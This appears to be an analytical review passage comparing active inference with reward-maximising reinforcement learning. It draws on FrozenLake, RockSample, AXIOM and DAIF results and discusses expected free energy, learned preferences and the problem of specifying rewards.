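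The results so far take G as given. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) ask how G relates to the variational free energy that an agent minimises in perception. Earlier in 2026, Nuijten and colleagues showed that one can plan with G by minimising variational free energy in a model with added "epistemic priors", which are terms that favour informative states and observations. The later paper proves that these priors amount to a set of entropy terms, and that planning needs one more entropy term.

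The construction is easiest to follow when the agent's predictions match its own model. Minimising variational free energy then favours both high expected reward and randomness in the agent's actions, as Soft Actor-Critic does. Adding the entropy of the action given the state cancels the preference for randomness, leaving only expected reward. Nuijten and colleagues take this planning correction from work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2024). Without it, the calculation can produce a future that depends on lucky outcomes and that no policy could bring about.

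Subtracting the entropy of the next state, given the current state and action, turns expected reward into risk. In a fully observed MDP with a known model, this gives the same objective as sophisticated inference, which supports the account by Da Costa and colleagues. The remaining terms penalise ambiguity and reward novelty, which is information about the model's unknown parameters. Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference unites perception, learning and decision-making under the single objective of minimising free energy. The derivation qualifies this claim, because one must add these terms to the free energy used for perception to get planning by G.

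Nuijten and colleagues tested the terms in RockSample, a standard POMDP benchmark. In their version, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid can check three rocks from a distance, sample the ones it thinks are good, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. The agent with all the terms retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks and earned 4.01 on average. Agents without the novelty term, including one that planned for expected reward, went straight to the exit and earned 1.

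All of these agents held their beliefs about the rocks fixed while planning. None could plan to check a rock and then sample it only if the reading was good, so checking had no value without the novelty term. A Bayes-optimal planner would account for what it could learn and check the rocks to gain more reward. The experiment is good evidence that an information bonus can compensate for a planner's failure to consider its own future learning, but it does not compare active inference with optimal reward maximisation.

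## What happened when both kinds of agent were given the same task?

In the main experiment, an active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent did equally well while the goal stayed in one place. When the goal moved, the active inference agent scored far higher. However, its designers had built the possible goal positions into its model as a hidden state, which they had not done for the other agents.

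### The frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues used a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning. An agent starts in the corner of a 3 × 3 grid of ice and has to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row. The frisbee is on square 6 and the hole on square 8, or the reverse. Both squares are three moves from the start. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of them, or after 15 steps. The agent scores 100 for reaching the frisbee and 0 otherwise.

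Two of the five agents were Q-learners, which are model-free. One made a random move 10% of the time, while the other began by moving at random and gradually stopped. A Bayesian model-based learner kept probability distributions over the effects of its moves and the location of the reward. It drew 50 possible models from these distributions and chose the move with the best average value. (Sajid and colleagues call this Thompson sampling, but the usual version draws one model and acts on it, so its choices vary more while it is uncertain.)

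The fourth agent used standard active inference. Its log-preference was 4 for the frisbee and −4 for the hole, so it preferred the frisbee by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. The last agent was the same but had no preferences.

Each agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 200 times. In one version of the task, the frisbee stayed on square 6. In the other, the frisbee and the hole changed places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

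| Agent | Average score, goal fixed | Average score, goal moving |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian model-based learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

The Q-learner that began with random moves scored only 80.44 with a fixed goal because the averages include the early episodes. The agent without preferences found the frisbee half the time because it had no reason to favour either square. It could learn where both the frisbee and the hole were by reaching either one.

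Each time the goal moved, the first Q-learner lost the equivalent of about 32 episodes, the Bayesian learner about 35, and the active inference agent one.

### Why one agent recovered so quickly

The active inference agent's model had 18 hidden states, one for each combination of nine squares and two contexts. The frisbee was on square 6 in one context and square 8 in the other. When the agent fell into a hole where it expected the frisbee, only the other context explained the fall well, so the agent went to the other square in the next episode.

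The Bayesian learner had no such variable. It treated the reward's location as fixed and estimated it by counting. After 100 successes on a square, such a learner needs about 100 failures there before its estimate falls to one half. Sajid and colleagues found that this agent needed more episodes to recover each time the goal moved, because old counts had piled up.

A simple rule would have done as well as active inference. An agent following it returns to the square where the frisbee was last time and, after a fall, tries the other one. It loses half an episode on average at the start, when it has to guess, and one episode at each swap. Its expected score is 98.9, the same as the active inference agent's and the highest possible for an agent that can't predict the swaps. The rule uses neither free energy nor probability, but it assumes that the frisbee is always on one of two squares.

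The task also does little to distinguish minimising G from maximising reward. Squares 6 and 8 offer the same information, so an agent seeking information has no reason to prefer one over the other. The episode ends as soon as the agent learns which context it is in, so it never needs to change its plan partway, which means a fixed action sequence does as well as a state-action policy. A reward-maximising planner with the same 18-state model would have gone to the same squares.

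Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that they compared active inference with "standard (i.e., naive)" reinforcement learning. They say a Bayesian learner with more design choices, such as explicit beliefs about contexts, might perform similarly, but leave that comparison to future research. They still describe active inference as a natural way for agents to adapt to changing environments. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that an agent whose model includes the possible changes can recognise one from a single observation, while other agents have to relearn.

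Da Costa and colleagues, including Sajid and Friston, cite the experiment in their 2023 paper for "marked improvements" in volatile environments. In an appendix, they instead emphasise that the active inference agent and the Bayesian learner behaved similarly when preferences encoded the rewards. The evidence for this similarity comes from a second experiment and is stronger than the evidence for the improvements.

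### Giving the agents equivalent goals

Sajid and colleagues kept the frisbee in one place and varied the rewards for the frisbee, the hole and the remaining squares. They converted these rewards into log-preferences for the active inference agent. For example, a penalty of 100 became a log-preference of −log 5. They ran 100 agents of each kind for 100 episodes. The last three columns show the average score.

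| Frisbee | Hole | Other squares | Q-learning | Bayesian learning | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 39.94 | 44.00 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −100 | 0 | 95.56 | 99.77 | 99.52 |
| 100 | 0 | −10 | 96.00 | 99.89 | 99.47 |
| 100 | −100 | −10 | 96.47 | 99.79 | 99.58 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 95.32 | 99.74 | 99.50 |

Whenever the frisbee had a positive reward, the Bayesian learner and the active inference agent took close to the minimum of three moves per episode. With no rewards at all, both wandered until they reached the frisbee or the hole by chance, while the Q-learner went round in circles. When the only incentive was a penalty for the hole, all three circled until time ran out.

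Sajid and colleagues conclude that there is an "implicit equivalence" between active inference and Bayesian model-based reinforcement learning if one treats preferences as a reward function. They caution that FrozenLake does not represent all environments, and suggest that a maze with a distracting source of noise and no reward might reveal differences. This would fit the theory, since G differs from expected reward through entropy and information, and neither matters much in FrozenLake.

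### Behaviour without rewards

In further simulations, Sajid and colleagues removed all the agent's preferences and let it learn how its observations depended on its location and the context. A new observation would change the agent's beliefs more where it has made few observations, so G favours places it has seldom visited. In its first episode, the agent walked from square 1 through 2 and 3 to 6 without retracing its steps. In later episodes it took new routes.

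Sajid and colleagues argue that a reward-maximising agent would have no motive for this exploration, because learning would not bring it any reward. This is true by definition, but in practice many reinforcement learning researchers add a bonus for novelty or information. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge this, but regard such bonuses as heuristics that do not follow from the goal of maximising reward. They also expect an active inference agent without preferences to stop behaving purposefully in an unchanging environment once it has nothing left to learn.

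They then let the agent learn its preferences. It started with equal counts for a positive, negative and neutral score, and added to the count for whatever score it observed at each time step. The normalised counts served as C, the preference distribution. If each observation adds one to a starting count of one, five falls into the hole at the same time step raise the preference for a negative score at that step from 1/3 to 6/8. The agent then becomes more likely to fall in again, and each further fall raises the preference more.

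Agents came to seek whichever they happened to encounter early on, the hole or the frisbee. When the agent learned both its preferences and how observations depended on states, it explored at first, then settled on the hole, and after five trials went straight there.

Judged by the game's score, this agent was minimising its reward. Sajid and colleagues count it as successful because, in active inference, an agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it. They admit that such "ulterior motives" are undesirable if the aim is to solve the designer's intended task. The definition may suit a biologist who wants to explain why an animal returns to a familiar burrow. But an engineer can't use it to tell a good outcome from a bad one, since an agent that reliably does the wrong thing also meets it.

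### Do preferences avoid the problem of specifying rewards?

Reward functions are hard to write, and an agent may learn bad behaviour from a poor one. Sajid and colleagues ask, for instance, whether an agent controlling a thermostat should earn reward for turning on the heating only in winter. They write that active inference "bypasses this problem" by replacing the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes.

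This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's later remark that one can interpret a reward function as a log-preference or the other way round. Da Costa and colleagues agree, and their theorems rely on turning rewards into preferences. Any mistake in the reward function carries over into the preferences. A thermostat agent rewarded for having the heating on, instead of for a comfortable temperature, will overheat the house, and so will one with a strong preference for seeing that the heating is on. The frozen lake is a real example. With a penalty for the hole and nothing for the frisbee, the active inference agent scored 0, like the other two.

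The designer of an active inference agent also has to get the strength of its preferences right, because that determines their weight relative to entropy and information. A reward maximiser doesn't have this problem, since the scale of its rewards makes no difference.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, measured how much the choice of preferences matters. Their agents had to cross an empty 3 × 3 grid from the top left to the bottom right corner, without knowing in advance where each move would lead. They planned four moves ahead, which gives 256 action sequences, of which six reach the goal. The researchers varied two features of C:

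- "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while "soft" preferences spread it according to distance from that square.
- With "goal shaping", the agent had a different target square for each time step, which marked out a route. Without it, the agent had the same preferences at every step.

They trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes. With hard preferences and goal shaping, every agent reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft preferences and goal shaping, the agents took longer to learn and some still failed occasionally. Without goal shaping, success rates fell sharply around episode 50, then recovered and stayed at 60% or more in most episodes. But these agents learned more about the grid and found all six routes, which might help them if one became blocked.

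The agents without goal shaping struggled partly because G can favour an untried plan over a known route to the goal. Suppose C gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A route that the agent knows well passes through three other squares and then reaches the goal, for a total risk of 13.9. If the agent has never tried a sequence and thinks each step could leave it on any square with equal probability, the risk is 1.9 per step, or 7.6 over four steps. The agent therefore prefers the untried sequence. If it maximised the expected log-preference alone, it would take the known route, which totals −13.9 against −16.4 for the untried sequence.

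Torresan and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations, where some failing sequences became more probable than successful ones. The agents still reached the goal in most episodes, because they added up the probabilities of all sequences starting with the same move, and the six successful sequences together favoured moving right or down. The researchers see an implicit drive to explore in this behaviour, but it also means that a designer can specify the right goal and still get the wrong plan.

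They conclude that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Soft and hard preferences resemble dense and sparse rewards, and goal shaping resembles reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for intermediate progress. So the designer still faces the specification problem, but when choosing the preferences, C, instead of a reward function.

Sajid and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. One is that agents can learn their preferences. They can, but the hole-seeking agent shows that these preferences depend on what happens to the agent and may not be the ones anyone wanted. Torresan and colleagues note that designers generally have to specify preferences in advance because active inference agents cannot usually learn what they should do. An agent could instead learn preferences from human demonstrations, but reinforcement learning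 researchers can also infer reward functions from demonstrations.

They also reply that matching a distribution differs from maximising reward. A maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches its preferences also spends some time in less preferred ones. This difference is real when preferences are moderately strong, and it could make the effects of a small error less extreme. It does not help when the designer has given the agent a preference for the wrong outcome, because the agent will still seek that outcome most of the time. Matching is also not unique to active inference. Sajid and colleagues themselves mention a reinforcement learning algorithm that matches the states an agent visits to a target distribution.

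### Results on harder tasks

Results on a 3 × 3 grid provide little evidence about performance on the problems reinforcement learning researchers usually work on. In 2023 Da Costa and colleagues called it an open question whether active inference could scale to those problems. They named two obstacles, which also affect model-based reinforcement learning: the number of action sequences to evaluate and the difficulty of learning a model's structure as well as its parameters.

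*AXIOM* (2025), from researchers at the company VERSES and several universities, addresses the second obstacle with an agent of the same name that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. The agent divides each image into objects, sorts them into types, and learns a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, and what makes an object switch between them. It adds components to its model when the existing ones explain an observation badly, and regularly merges redundant ones. To plan, it scores action sequences by the reward it expects from the game plus the information it expects to gain.

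The researchers designed ten games and gave each agent 10,000 steps per game. In six games, AXIOM earned more reward on average than both BBF, a model-free algorithm, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. In Hunt, for example, it earned 206, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It tied with the better of the two in another two games. In Cross and Drive, its reported average was lower than both of theirs, although the researchers write that it did at least as well in every game.

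This is good evidence that an agent can learn quickly if it starts with suitable assumptions about objects, but not that the information term in G helps. When the researchers removed that term, so that the agent planned only for reward, the average rose in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. They explain that the term can draw the agent to states that are informative but reduce its reward. Sajid and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the game Doom in which agents with an information term did better than agents without it, so the effect seems to depend on the task and perhaps on how long the agent has to use what it learns.

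Removing the merging step lowered scores far more in some games, from an average of 206 to 48 in Hunt and from 190 to 45 in Gold. Much of AXIOM's advantage therefore comes from its model, as on the frozen lake. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's core assumptions by hand and have not yet tested it on more complex games such as Atari or Minecraft.

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write that active inference had not yet "delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL". They propose combining it with distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole probability distribution of its future reward instead of only the average. Their algorithm, DAIF, groups similar states in a compressed representation and learns the reward distribution from that representation. It does not need to predict how the environment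 will change from step to step, so it avoids searching through action sequences.

They tested DAIF on 19 control tasks with simulated robots, including soft-bodied ones and some that the agent could see only through a camera. DAIF had the best average rank in each of the three groups of tasks, for both learning speed and final performance. Its average ranks for final performance were 1.6, 1.5 and 2.0, where 1 is best, compared with 2.0, 2.6 and 3.8 for the same algorithm without the active inference component. Ranks do not measure how large the differences were, but this comparison isolates the contribution of the added component better than the FrozenLake experiment did.

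A smaller test suggests that the improvement comes from simplifying the environment. Akgül and colleagues built a grid world in which reward depended only on position along a single hidden line. As the distance to the goal grew, DAIF kept reaching it while a model-based learner and a distributional learner failed. In a version where the agent could not reduce the grid to such a line, DAIF did no better than the distributional learner.

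DAIF differs greatly from the agents in the theorems. Akgül and colleagues construct its preference distribution from an ordinary reward function, and DAIF chooses actions for their expected future reward. They note that it has no explicit expected free energy objective and no separate term for information. Its results show that ideas from active inference can improve a reward-maximising algorithm, but not whether an agent does better by minimising G than by maximising reward.
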